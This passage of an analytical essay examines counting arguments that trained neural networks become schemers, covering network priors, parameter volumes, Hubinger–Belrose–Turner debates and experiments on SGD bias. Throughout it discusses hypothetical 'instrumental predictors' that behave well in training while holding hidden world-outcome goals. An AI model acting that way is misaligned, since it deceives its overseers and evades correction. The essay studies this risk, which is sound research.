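Commenters on the AI Optimists essay later discussed what counting adds once the possibilities are weighted, and one of them contrasted a lottery with a biased coin. Most lottery tickets lose and every ticket has the same chance, so yours will probably lose. Now suppose a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost every possible value for its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the true value is close to 0.6. If some possibilities are far more probable than others, we learn very little from the number of wrong ones.

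Another commenter replied that one multiplies the number of possibilities by their probabilities, and that any such argument needs a measure. That is correct, and the Bayesian formula for the counting argument does this. But it means that "there are many such goals" is no longer a reason by itself, and that all the disagreement is now about which measure to use.

### Generalization as evidence about goals

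The parody applies to pretraining if we count functions from contexts to next tokens. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and equal weight on every function, a model would assign all 128,000 the same probability in any context absent from its training data. Its loss there would be ln 128,000, or about 11.8 nats per token, however much text it had trained on. Real language models do far better on new text. So the fourth premise is false if we count functions, and the strict argument fails.

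However, we can't tell from a model's good predictions on new text whether it is an instrumental predictor. A network that overfits makes mistakes on new examples of the kind it trained on, so ordinary test data is enough to detect overfitting. An instrumental predictor does well on those examples for the same reason it does well in training.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is very low, perhaps 0.1% or less. The parody alone can't justify a number that small, because it only removes one reason to expect schemers. A probability that low also requires evidence that training disfavours them, and Belrose and Pope only sketch that case. To rescue the counting argument, its defenders would need a measure on networks that gives generalization enough weight for a small transformer to learn addition from 992 examples. Among networks that predict text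 well, the measure would still have to give instrumental predictors most of the weight.

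## Counting parameter settings instead of functions

SGD adjusts weights, so we could count settings of the weights instead of functions. The two counts can differ enormously, because many settings compute the same function and some functions have far more settings than others. If the functions that generalize have enough settings, a randomly chosen setting that fits the training data will probably generalize, even though most functions that fit the data don't.

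### The network prior

The parameter-function map is the rule that assigns to each setting of the weights, w, the function that a network with those weights computes. Before training, a program draws the starting weights at random from an initialization distribution. Let p(w) be the probability of drawing w. The network prior of a function f is then

P(f) = sum of p(w) over all settings w that compute f.

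Many functions can express the same goal, since two networks that both aim at paperclips might differ in what they know or how they plan. The prior of a goal g is therefore

P(g) = sum of P(f) over all functions f that express g.

Here f is defined on every possible input, including those that never appear in training. This gives a definite meaning to the prior weight π(g) in the Bayesian version of the counting argument. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) uses a sum of the same form to find the total prior probability of the functions at a given level of complexity.

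A very small network shows how the map works. It has one unit, which reads two bits, multiplies each by a weight, adds a third number called the bias, and answers yes if the total is above zero. If each of the three numbers can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. There are 16 functions from two bits to yes or no, and the settings divide among them very unevenly:

| Function | Settings | Network prior |
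|---|---|---|
| Always no | 12 | 44% |
| Always yes | 4 | 15% |
| Eleven others, such as "both bits are 1" | 1 each | 4% each |
| Three others, such as "exactly one bit is 1" | 0 | 0 |

Equal weight on functions would give "always no" a probability of 1/16, or about 6%. Suppose a learner sees that the answers for 00 and 01 are both no. Four functions fit these answers, so with equal weight on functions, "always no" has a probability of 25%, and the learner knows nothing about the other two rows. Fifteen settings fit, and 12 of them compute "always no", so with equal weight on settings its probability is 80%.

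Counting settings therefore lets a learner draw conclusions about cases it hasn't seen, but those conclusions may be wrong. If the true rule is to copy the first bit, this learner is 80% confident in a function that gets both of the remaining rows wrong.

### Why some functions have more settings

In the small network, a bias of −1 makes the two weights almost irrelevant, since eight of their nine combinations give "always no". Larger networks can also have weights that don't affect the output. Many use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If such a unit's bias is negative enough, it always outputs zero, and the weights leading out of it can take any value. With 1,000 such weights at 32 bits each, 2^32,000 settings compute the same function. A function that needs fewer units leaves more weights free to vary.

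A network can also compute one function by several methods. In the three-bit example, the rule was to answer yes when the first bit is 1. A network could copy the first bit, or read the three bits as a binary number and check whether the number is at least 4. Both methods give the same table, so the parameter settings for either method contribute to the same P(f).

Symmetries add many more settings, but most symmetries don't affect the comparison. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. A layer of 1,000 units has about 4 × 10^2567 orderings. These orderings multiply the number of settings for nearly every function by the same factor, which cancels when we compare two functions. A symmetry changes the odds only if it applies to some functions but not others.

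For example, a network with two weights, a and b, might output a × b × the input. If each weight is drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, the product is within 0.01 of zero 5.6% of the time, but within 0.01 of 0.5 only 0.69% of the time. The network is therefore about eight times as likely to multiply its input by roughly zero as by roughly a half. This is because b can take any value when a is zero, whereas a product of 0.5 requires b to equal 0.5/a. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the ratio rises to about 15, so demanding a closer fit increases the advantage of the function that leaves a weight free.

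Singular learning theory studies this effect in general. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, describes it as a theory of Bayesian statistics with assumptions weak enough to cover neural networks. It relates a network's probability after seeing data to the geometry of the settings that fit well. The theory would be very useful here if we could apply it to goals, but *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns against relying on its approximations for real networks. According to the essay, the theory gives the exact Bayesian answer as the amount of data goes to infinity, but with finite data the errors might be exponentially large in the number of parameters.

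Simple functions don't necessarily have more parameter settings, since we could design a map that assigns most settings to a very complicated function. Skalse, in *All of Joar Skalse's Comments + Replies*, accepts that in neural networks, simpler functions probably do have more of this local freedom. He also attributes differences in how architectures generalize to differences in their parameter-function maps, so a count for one architecture might not hold for another. For example, the single unit above can't compute "exactly one bit is 1" under any setting, but a network with one more layer can.

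### A line and eight ways to memorize

Hubinger responded to the parody about overfitting by asking readers to find the mistake in an argument about a learner whose data points lie on a line. The learner uses a prior over programs that gives shorter ones more weight. The flawed argument is that there is only one way to implement a line but many ways to memorize the points, because a memorizing program can do anything on other inputs, so memorizing has more total weight and the learner will memorize.

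Belrose and Pope would object to the step from "more ways" to "more weight". Hubinger thinks that step is valid and that the mistake is claiming there is only one way to implement a line. Many different programs draw the same line, and one can also take the shortest and add comments or other code that does nothing.

Suppose every program is a 10-bit string, and the machine ignores any bits after the working part. The line needs 4 bits, and eight different memorizing functions need 9 bits each.

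| | Bits needed | Free bits | Strings per function | Functions | Strings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 4 | 6 | 64 | 1 | 64 |
| Memorizing | 9 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 16 |

Eight of the nine functions memorize, but together they have only a quarter as many strings as the line. If we draw one of these 80 strings at random, we get the line 80% of the time.

The number of functions still affects the odds. The odds would be even with 32 memorizing functions of the same length, and memorizing would be more likely with more than 32. To rule that out, we need to know how the number of memorizing functions grows with their length.

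Suppose a rule takes 20 bits, and a memorizing program takes 10 bits plus one for each answer it lists, with yes and no as the only answers. If there are 100 known cases and 50 unseen ones, there are 2^50 ways to fill in the unseen cases, and each program takes 160 bits. Each fills a fraction 2^−160 of all long strings, so together they fill

2^50 × 2^−160 = 2^−110.

The rule fills 2^−20 of the space, which makes it 2^90 times as likely as all the memorizing programs combined. With 500 unseen cases there would be 2^500 memorizing programs, but each would take 610 bits, so their total would still be 2^−110. Each extra unseen case doubles the number of memorizing programs and halves the weight of each. Only the known cases change the odds, because each one adds a bit to every memorizing program and none to the rule. More data therefore makes the rule more likely here, whereas it made no difference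 when every function had equal weight.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* reports much the same cancellation in small networks, where the number of functions grows exponentially with complexity while the prior weight of each one shrinks.

### What Hubinger had been counting

Belrose and Pope posted their AI Optimists essay on 27 February 2024. In the discussion that followed, Hubinger agreed that counting arguments don't work in function space, but said the ones he liked had always been about parameterizations, meaning settings of the weights.

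Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, asked in disbelief how Hubinger's talk could have said there was only one fully aligned model, since a network's internal symmetries alone would give that model a vast number of parameter settings. Turner had written two papers on how many policies seek power, and now calls himself an expert on irrelevant counting arguments. Hubinger replied that the talk explained the idea at a very high level. He disputed Turner's suggestion that the number of settings would be uncountable, and said he usually prefers priors that limit total computation, so that only finitely many programs count.

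The questions after the talk give some support to both of them. Someone asked whether "model space" meant a network's behaviour or its parameters, and Hubinger answered that he might mean either. He said the match between them wasn't quite one to one, because a network can implement the same function in multiple ways, but that it was "pretty close". So he did have parameters in mind in 2022. But his later defence depends on the match being very uneven. If it were close to one to one, counting parameter settings would give nearly the same result as counting functions, and the parody about overfitting would apply to both.

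Hubinger and Turner agreed on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Hubinger said he would be happy to run a counting argument over the real parameter space, but that nobody understands that space well enough to do so effectively. Turner said this was basically his view too, and asked what Hubinger had been counting instead. Hubinger answered that he uses the most realistic prior that one can still reason about at a high level, such as one that favours small circuits or fast programs.

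This weakens the original argument considerably. It began as a count of things a network could care about, but Hubinger's defence turns it into a claim about an idealized prior used in place of the real one. The count of Christs, Luthers and Pascals is evidence about real networks only if the idealized prior resembles the network prior in the relevant way. Turner thinks a repaired argument would have to estimate what volume of parameter space leads to scheming, which is much harder than counting functions. He suggests that anyone who could do this could probably also make fundamental contributions to the theory of why networks generalize.

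Turner's criticism explicitly covers pretraining followed by light training on human feedback, without training on goals or autonomous tasks. Hubinger defended counting arguments in general but thought deception unlikely in purely predictive models.

### Whether a weighted count is still a count

Belrose rejects indifference over anything, not just over functions. She thinks the correct calculation weights parameter settings by the distribution that programmers use to initialize the network. Since this doesn't assume that all settings are equally likely, she wouldn't call it a counting argument, though she allowed that the disagreement might be about words.

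In *Counting arguments in AI safety*, the commenter who discussed an enormous transformer proposed considering every way to assign its weights in a fixed number format. In the usual 32-bit format, only about 8% of the possible values are between 0.001 and 1,000 in size. Most of the rest are extremely large or extremely small. If we counted every setting equally, we would be describing networks that nobody would start training from or end up with.

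The prior also depends on how the network is initialized. Programmers often start biases at zero, which leaves nine settings in the two-bit network. The prior of "always no" stays at 44%, but "always yes" and "both bits are 1" fall to zero, while "at least one bit is 1" rises from 4% to 11%. In a real network, SGD could then move the bias away from zero and reach functions that had zero prior probability. The network prior therefore gives definite probabilities at initialization, but these are not necessarily the probabilities of what training will produce.

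Belrose also asked for the argument that more settings of the weights lead to scheming than to aligned models. She said that counting functions at least makes it clear why someone might think schemers outnumber aligned models, but that the claim about weights is empirical and could easily be false. She is right, and nobody in the exchange offered a measurement or a derivation. A participant who defended Hubinger's reading of his own talk also conceded that there are no solid counting arguments, only a reasonable intuition. But Belrose's point is equally a reason not to assume that most settings are harmless. She defended the essay's title by saying that "no evidence" can fairly describe a negligible amount, and a count of goals does seem to provide very little evidence if the volumes are unknown.

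Some defenders think unwanted generalization still dominates the weighted count. In the discussion of the AI Optimists essay, one of them said that under any reasonable formalization of the network prior, the low-loss networks that generalize in unwanted ways vastly outweigh the others. The critic asked in reply why this doesn't rule out image classifiers, speech synthesis and assistants that follow instructions in languages absent from their instruction training. The critic also cited an experiment in which a game-playing agent was trained by reinforcement learning to collect a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of going to the coin. Placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this. Astronomically many strange policies would also have fitted those episodes, but the agent learned the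 intended one.

This is good evidence that the strange policies carry little weight. But moving the coin meant that the agent's mistake lowered its reward, whereas more varied data wouldn't penalize an instrumental predictor. The comparison with overfitting has the same problem.

### Whether networks contain algorithms to count

Hubinger sometimes said that a valid counting argument needs to count algorithms rather than functions, and he said the same of the argument that most goals give an AI reason to seek power. Algorithms are more fine-grained than functions, because two different algorithms can compute the same function. They are coarser than settings of the weights, because reordering the units in a layer changes the weights but not the algorithm.

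Belrose suspected, with 40–50% confidence, that this view rests on three assumptions, all of which she rejects: that there is an objective fact about which algorithm a network implements, that algorithms are things like circuits or computer programs rather than networks, and that we can count algorithms separately from both the network and its function.

With weights of 1 and 0 and a bias of zero, the small network answers yes whenever the first bit is 1. We could describe this as copying the first bit, or as computing a weighted sum and comparing it with zero. If these are two algorithms, the network implements both, and the total depends on how we describe the network. To count them as one, we need a rule for deciding when two descriptions are of the same algorithm, and that rule has to work for networks with a trillion weights.

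Some claims about a network's internal computation are still meaningful, because researchers can change its activations and see what happens, which can rule out some descriptions. But telling some mechanisms apart isn't enough for a count, which requires sorting every possible network into groups that don't overlap.

A parameter-space argument can avoid most of this problem. Without counting algorithms, we can sort parameter settings by the functions they compute, and sort those functions by how they behave in situations outside training, such as a safe opportunity to gain power. This method can't distinguish two networks that compute the same function, even if one aims at accuracy and the other at paperclips. That matters only for a network with a world-outcome goal that no possible input would lead it to act on, which is not the case people usually worry about.

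Belrose suggested the neural network Gaussian process to anyone who wanted a realistic prior. In many architectures, as the layers of a randomly initialized network become wider, its outputs on any set of inputs approach a joint normal distribution. One can calculate how the outputs for different inputs vary together, and from that how probable a given set of outputs is, without sampling any networks. A related tool, the neural tangent kernel, approximates the effect of training.

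Hubinger welcomed this as the kind of counting argument he likes, but warned that it is very hard to get from such low-level properties to high-level ones such as deception. Belrose replied that someone should then make the argument, because she hadn't seen it. The argument would have to specify which inputs reveal a world-outcome goal and what a network with that goal outputs on them. The first such input might be a document that convincingly shows training is over, and the outputs would depend on the goal and on whatever plan the network had formed. The Gaussian process assigns a probability to any such list of outputs but can't produce the list.

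### Ten thousand bits or a hundred

In a 2023 dialogue about what kinds of minds machine learning is likely to produce, Ronny Fernandez and Nate Soares tried to move from counting programs to counting trained networks. They discussed whether an AI would come to share human values without any deliberate effort to align it, so their numbers don't apply directly to prediction goals.

Fernandez said he used to put the odds of this at around 2^−10,000 to 1, and still thought he could defend that figure for a search over Python programs. Soares took his reasoning to be that if it takes 10,000 bits to write human values as a Python program, a random program has a 1 in 2^10,000 chance of containing them. But for all Fernandez knew, human values might take very few bits to specify in a trained network. Soares replied that he could see enough ways for a network to turn out that specifying them would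 still take at least 100 bits. He later gave a rough calculation based on 33 or more "knobs", each with ten or more settings, all of which have to be right. That makes at least 10^33 combinations, or about 2^110.

Soares also pointed out that we should count how many more bits are needed to specify human values once we know that the network fits its training data, rather than how many are needed from scratch. Suppose values take 10,000 bits, but any network that predicts human writing well must already contain 9,950 of them. Then only 50 bits remain, and the odds are 1 in 2^50 instead of 1 in 2^10,000. Conditioning on low loss in Bayes' theorem makes the same correction.

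Soares said he was trying to find out how far they disagreed about the difference between counting programs, weighted by length, and counting "the number of ways that a model can be (weighted by SGD-accessibility)". The second count is closer to what we need, but the 33 knobs don't measure it, because that would require the knobs to be independent and SGD to have no preference among the settings of each one. Soares said that correlations between the knobs and mistakes in his view of SGD's biases were each far more likely than 1 in 2^100, and that he wouldn't bet at anything like those odds.

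One reader objected that going from 2^−10,000 to something like 2^−100 is a change of almost 3,000 orders of magnitude, and that whatever process produced the first number should have lost all credibility. Others defended the first number as the output of one simple model, and said the speakers never meant it as an overall estimate. That is a fair reading of the dialogue, but if the chance that the model is wrong is far larger than the number it gives, we learn almost nothing from the exponent.

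Another suggestion in the dialogue is that even for trained networks, the range of possibilities is so wide that a counting argument still more or less works. A commenter replied that the same argument would have shown GPT-3 to be impossible, since there are more hacks that achieve low loss than hacks that are useful to people. Soares himself said he didn't know how to formalize the claim that there are many ways to do well in training. Another commenter proposed testing the claim by training many models and checking whether they generalize alike. Like the test Bengio and colleagues suggest, this could miss behaviour that appears only on untested inputs.

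The commenter with the enormous transformer made a similar argument in *Counting arguments in AI safety*, but treated pretraining as a separate step. The commenter put the chance of friendliness at around 1 in 10^9999 for a superintelligent network with random weights, perhaps 20% for one developed from a pretrained base model, and perhaps 50% after further training. These were the first numbers that came to mind, offered only as an illustration. By these estimates, though, learning that the network came from pretraining changes the odds by nearly ten thousand orders of magnitude.

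### What the argument would have to show

The 10-bit example suggests that a long list of possible goals is worth much less than it seems. Suppose that an instrumental predictor needs e bits more than a plain predictor before we say what its goal is. Those bits pay for recognizing that it is in training, planning on its own behalf and having a place to hold a goal. Naming one of 2^k possible goals then takes another k bits. All these networks together have a weight of

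2^k × 2^−(e + k) = 2^−e.

The number of possible goals no longer affects the comparison. If a prediction goal needs d extra bits, world-outcome goals occupy more parameter settings only if e is less than d. With e at 30 and d at 20, prediction goals occupy 1,024 times as many settings as world-outcome goals, whether there are a thousand possible world-outcome goals or a trillion. Giving some world-outcome goals shorter names than others doesn't change this, because their shares of the possible settings of the free bits can't add up to more than 100%.

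Byrnes reaches a related conclusion from the other side. In the AI Optimists discussion, he describes counting and simplicity as two sides of the same coin, because a simpler specification leaves more bits that can take any value. His unfinished specification, "the goal is", gets its weight from being short. The important quantity is therefore the number of bits needed to specify the slot and the machinery around it, which can't be estimated by listing possible goals from "aardvark" onwards.

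Real weights aren't bits in a program, so the formula only suggests where to look. To make a sound argument in parameter space, researchers would first need a test that sorts networks with equally low prediction loss into those with prediction goals, those with world-outcome goals and those with no goal. They would then need to estimate how much probability the initialization distribution gives each group. They could deliberately train an instrumental predictor, as Huang and colleagues trained networks to generalize badly, and compare the volume around it with the volume around an ordinary predictor of equal loss. But that would measure the volume for only one goal and one way of implementing it, so they would also have to add up the volumes for all the others without counting any region twice. To conclude that pretraining probably produces an instrumental predictor, they would have to show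 that this total exceeds the combined total for the other two groups, and that SGD reaches the groups roughly in proportion to their volumes.

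## What has been measured about the biases of neural networks

The last two premises of the pretraining argument hold that a class of goals has prior probability roughly in proportion to its size, and that training selects goals according to those probabilities. Experimenters have tested similar claims about functions. They drew the weights of small networks at random, recorded which functions the networks computed most often, and then checked whether SGD finds the same ones.

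### Random networks and simple functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a network with two hidden layers of 40 units each that takes seven bits as input and outputs yes or no. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions, and the network could express almost all of them. The researchers sampled up to 10 billion settings of the weights and counted how often each function came up.

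If every function had equal weight, a sample of 10 billion would almost certainly contain no function twice. In fact, a few functions came up again and again. Their frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, under which the function in place r on the list has probability

P(r) = 1 ÷ (r × ln 2^128) ≈ 1 ÷ (89 × r).

The most common function therefore has a probability of about 1.1%, and the thousandth most common about 0.001%. If the law holds for every function, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. That figure is an extrapolation, because 10 billion draws are too few to measure probabilities far below one in 10 billion.

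The common functions were all simple. The experimenters measured complexity by writing each function as a string of its 128 answers and applying a Lempel-Ziv measure, which works like file compression and gives a low score to strings with many repeated patterns. They had expected the common functions to be simple because of a theoretical result about input-output maps, which states that an output of complexity K has a probability of at most 2^(−aK + b), where a and b are constants that depend on the map. This upper limit prevents complex functions from being common but doesn't guarantee that every simple function is. A goal that is simple to describe could likewise have very little prior weight.

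Valle Pérez and colleagues recorded how a four-layer image network with random weights labelled 1,000 photographs. They measured each labelling's complexity by how many photographs were close to the boundary between the two labels. The more probable labellings were again simpler.

### Weakening the preference for simplicity

These experiments leave open whether the preference for simple functions is what makes trained networks generalize. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Chris Mingard and three colleagues tested this by weakening the preference. They used a network with seven-bit inputs and ten layers of 40 units, each of which squashes its input into the range from −1 to 1. In such a network, drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution makes complex functions more probable.

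With a standard deviation of 1, the prior probability of a single function fell with complexity about as fast as the number of functions rose, so each level of complexity had about the same total probability. With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions still had about 10^25 times the average probability, but there were so many complex functions that together they had most of the total.

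The experimenters then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until each got all 64 right, and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the 64 training answers. On simple targets, the version with the weaker bias toward simple functions made many more mistakes, and it typically learned functions more complex than the target. On very complex targets, both versions did badly. Because only the spread of the initial weights differed, this is good evidence that the prior matters and that SGD can't always make up for a bad one.

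The balance is also sensitive to small changes in the strength of the bias. If the prior weight of a function fell as 2^(−0.9K) instead of 2^(−K), the total weight at complexity K would grow as 2^(0.1K), so functions 100 bits more complex would have 1,024 times as much weight in total. To predict that training will find something simple, we therefore need to know how strongly networks favour simplicity, not just that they do.

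Networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 small photographs were too large for the full calculation, but they behaved similarly and generalized worse when their initial weights were more spread out. The paper also suggests that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimizer adds to the preference for simplicity at initialization. If so, the prior of a random network may be a poor guide to what pretraining produces.

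### Calculating the prior of a wide network

Counting random draws works only for functions common enough to appear in the sample. For larger networks, researchers use the Gaussian process that Belrose recommended as a realistic prior. It treats the outputs of a wide random network as jointly normal. This works because each output is a weighted sum over the units in the last hidden layer, and with random weights and thousands of units, that sum is close to normally distributed, as the total of many dice is. The architecture determines how strongly the outputs for different inputs vary together.

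Suppose that, across random networks, the outputs for two images each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9, and any output above zero means yes. A random network then gives both images the same answer about 86% of the time, compared with 50% if the outputs were uncorrelated. Among networks whose output for the first image is 1, the output for the second has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44, so 98% of them answer yes. If the correlation were only 0.2, 58% would. A randomly chosen network that fits the data can therefore generalize to inputs that its architecture treats as similar, even without SGD.

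### Whether SGD finds the same functions

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues used this approximation to compare training with random selection. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images and stopping as soon as it classified all of them correctly. They then recorded its answers on 100 test images and counted two networks as computing the same function if all 100 answers matched. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible functions under this definition.

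They trained a million such networks and drew a million functions from the Gaussian process after fitting it to the same training images. The two samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random draws. A function's probabilities under the two methods were typically within a factor of ten of each other, and a few dozen functions made up 90% of each sample. The trained networks got 1.88% of test images wrong on average, and the randomly drawn functions got 1.61% wrong. If all 10^30 functions were equally likely, the chance of making three or fewer mistakes on the 100 images would be about 1 in 10^25.

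The experimenters repeated the comparison on other tasks, using a popular variant of SGD called Adam:

| Task | Network | Training examples | Test examples | Average test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting clothes into two groups | Convolutional | 10,000 | 100 | 2.25% |
| Judging whether a film review is positive | Recurrent | 45,000 | 50 | 4.28% |
| Finding structure in the ionosphere | Three hidden layers of 256 units | 301 | 50 | 4.59% |

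In each case, the functions that training often found were also probable under random selection, although the match was less close than for the digits. The film review network is the closest to a language model, but it only had to answer one yes-or-no question about each whole review.

This experiment is the best evidence for the premise that training follows the prior, but it covers only common functions. Ten thousand to a million training runs can't measure a probability of one in a billion, and Mingard and colleagues say they can only conjecture that the agreement extends to functions with many errors. A test set of 100 images also misses rare differences. Two networks that disagree on one image in 1,000 have only about a 10% chance of disagreeing on any of the 100. Each "function" in the experiment is therefore a large group of functions that may behave differently on other images, and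 we don't know how SGD chooses within a group.

Methods with similar accuracy can still give functions different probabilities. The neural tangent kernel, which approximates training with tiny steps in an infinitely wide network, had an average error of 1.69%, between those of SGD and the Gaussian process. But only 65.8% of the SGD runs ended in a function that appeared in 10 million draws from the kernel.

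### Guess and check

Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested what SGD contributes in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023) by replacing it with a procedure they called guess and check, which draws random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly. The resulting networks did about as well on test data as networks trained with SGD. They proposed that good solutions take up more of parameter space than bad ones. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko contrast this volume hypothesis with the common view that networks generalize because of a bias in SGD.

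The method is practical only for tiny datasets. Flipping a coin to sort 32 images into two classes would get them all right about once in 4 billion tries. According to its slides, *Loss landscape is all you need* used training sets of 2 to 32 images and a network with more than 10,000 weights. The same network could also fit the training images while getting all 10,000 test images wrong, so its good results weren't inevitable. But Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar losses, and they acknowledge in the slides that SGD would do much better without this restriction.

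Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, also found that the comparison between SGD and guess and check depends on the initial weights. They trained 2,000 networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, starting from weights drawn evenly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done. SGD reached 83.6% test accuracy and guess and check reached 82.8%. With a standard initialization, which uses smaller weights, SGD reached 96.3% and guess and check stayed about the same.

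Large initial weights make a network's outputs very confident. Once it classifies the training images correctly, its loss is close to zero and the gradients are tiny, so SGD almost stops. Guess and check doesn't have this problem, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number doesn't change which class gets the higher score. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found, which already fit the training images. SGD improved nearly all of them on test images.

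The networks SGD finds tend to separate the classes by a wider margin than networks chosen at random from those that classify the training data correctly. This is partly because SGD keeps lowering the loss, and low loss is already a condition in the argument about pretraining. But SGD still did better than guess and check when Peleg and Hein stopped it early and compared networks with similar losses, so lower loss isn't the whole explanation.

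It isn't obvious why Mingard and colleagues found such close agreement. Their main comparison required random networks to output values close to 1 or −1 on the training images, which is stricter than requiring the right class because it also imposes a margin. They also used 10,000 training images instead of 16, which leaves far fewer ways to fit the training data and still be wrong on other images. The amount of data may matter more, since they found strong agreement even when they required only the right class, though they had to use a rougher approximation for that.

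Network size also affects generalization, which makes it risky to extrapolate from small networks. Peleg and Hein found that wider networks generalized better when trained with SGD, but width made little difference with guess and check. Adding layers made networks generalize worse with guess and check, and either worse or no differently with SGD. They therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, at least for such small training sets. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies networks that fill in a table of numbers by multiplying matrices, and proves that with guess and check they generalize worse as width increases and better as depth increases. If the benefit of width does come from SGD, an estimate of volumes could leave out much of what shapes a very wide language model.

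### A count that works

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that random selection can generalize even in large networks. They consider a network with D layers of W units and draw its weights evenly from all the settings that match n training examples to within a fixed precision. Suppose a smaller network, with d layers of w units, computes the true function. Then the large network's error rate on new examples is very probably no more than about

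w × d × W × D ÷ n,

leaving out constants and logarithms. If the large network has 10 layers of 1,000 units and the small one has 5 layers of 10, the top of this fraction is 500,000, although the large network has about 9 million weights.

The proof is a counting argument over parameter settings. We can build the small network into the large one in a huge number of ways, because most of the remaining weights can vary as long as they barely affect the output. Let V be the fraction of parameter space that these good settings fill. A bad setting with error rate ε matches all n examples with probability (1 − ε)^n, or roughly exp(−εn). Once εn is well above ln(1/V), the bad settings that match all n examples fill a fraction of parameter space much smaller than V, which gives the bound.

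This argument works, unlike a count of functions, because it specifies a measure and then uses the data to remove bad settings. But the data remove only settings that make mistakes on the kind of input used in training. An instrumental predictor that never makes such mistakes has an error rate of zero, so it is never removed, however large n is. The theorem gives no reason to expect more or fewer of these networks than ordinary predictors.

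Madhow and Wang also allow some of the training labels to be wrong, but the bound is then much weaker in wide networks. If a fixed share of labels is wrong, the bound is roughly that share times the number of units per layer, even with plenty of data. With 1,000 units per layer and 1% of labels wrong, the bound is 10, which is no help because an error rate can't exceed 1. The result is also about random selection in a simple kind of network, so it doesn't establish what SGD does in a language model.

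### The prior weight of a small language model

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose try to estimate how likely randomly drawn weights are to produce a particular trained network. Starting from the trained weights, they move in a random direction in parameter space until the network's outputs differ from the original's by more than a set amount, usually an average of 0.01 nats. They repeat this in many directions to map out a region, then calculate its probability under the initialization distribution.

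The estimated probability for Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, is 1 in 10^360,000,000. That is about 1.2 billion bits, or nearly 40 bits per weight, although a weight in the usual format uses only 32 bits. Either the true probability is much higher than estimated, or training has moved many weights to values that are very unlikely at initialization.

The region is extremely long in some directions and short in most, so randomly chosen directions usually miss the long ones. In 31 million dimensions, making a region just 1% larger in every direction multiplies its volume by about 10^134,000. The simplest version of the method therefore usually underestimates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude. To reduce the error, Scherlis and Belrose use records kept by the Adam optimizer to look more often in directions where the outputs change slowly. The method is very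 unlikely to overestimate by much, so they can treat a larger result as more accurate. They don't know how close any result is to the true volume.

This makes it hard to use the method to compare goals. An error of one part in a million in the exponent for Pythia changes the estimated volume by 360 orders of magnitude, while Carlsmith's example of 2^100 schemers for every non-schemer is a difference of only 30. The method did detect a larger difference, between an ordinary image classifier and one deliberately trained to generalize badly. However, the badly generalizing network had the larger volume for much of training and fell below the other only after about 30,000 steps.

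The estimate for Pythia also measures behaviour on only 20 passages of text, totalling 10,926 tokens. If a changed network behaved differently in one context per million, the difference would have only about a 1% chance of appearing in those passages. The mapped region could therefore include networks that act very differently in rare situations. It also leaves out any distant settings of the weights that produce the same behaviour, so it doesn't give the function's full prior probability.

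Even an exact volume wouldn't equal the probability that training produces the network. Scherlis and Belrose think real training probably doesn't sample all low-loss settings in proportion to the prior. In a simple model of training, weights settle much faster in directions where the loss is steep, which distorts the distribution within a region. They find it more plausible that the probability of training ending in a given region is roughly proportional to that region's prior probability. They also suggest that adaptive optimizers such as Adam may partly undo the advantage of simple functions, although Mingard and colleagues found that networks trained with Adam still roughly followed the prior.

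They propose instead measuring the fraction of the initialization distribution that leads to a given behaviour after training. That fraction would almost exactly equal the probability that SGD produces the behaviour, which the counting argument depends on.

### How quickly volume shrinks with loss

Singular learning theory describes the same geometry with a single number, the local learning coefficient λ. Let V(c) be the volume of weight settings near a solution that have a loss within c of the lowest loss there. As c gets smaller, V(c) shrinks roughly in proportion to c^λ. In a network with N weights, λ is N/2 if the loss curves upwards in every direction, and it can be lower if some directions are flat.

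In a network with two weights, x and y, and a loss of x² + y², the settings with a loss below c form a disc of area πc, so λ is 1. If y has no effect and the loss is just x², the settings form a strip of width 2√c, and λ is 1/2. Reducing c by a factor of 100 reduces the disc's area by a factor of 100 but the strip's width by a factor of only 10.

After training on n tokens, Bayesian odds hardly distinguish between settings whose average losses differ by less than 1/n. The weight of a solution is therefore roughly V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ). If two solutions have equally low loss but their values of λ differ by 10, then after 10 trillion tokens this difference alone favours the solution with the lower λ by a factor of 10^130. So even a small difference in λ could outweigh a very large ratio in the number of possible goals.

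The local learning coefficient, λ, gives only the rate at which a region's volume shrinks. Two regions can shrink at the same rate even if one is much larger. This is one reason Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume itself. According to their paper, researchers have used λ to measure the complexity of networks and their components.

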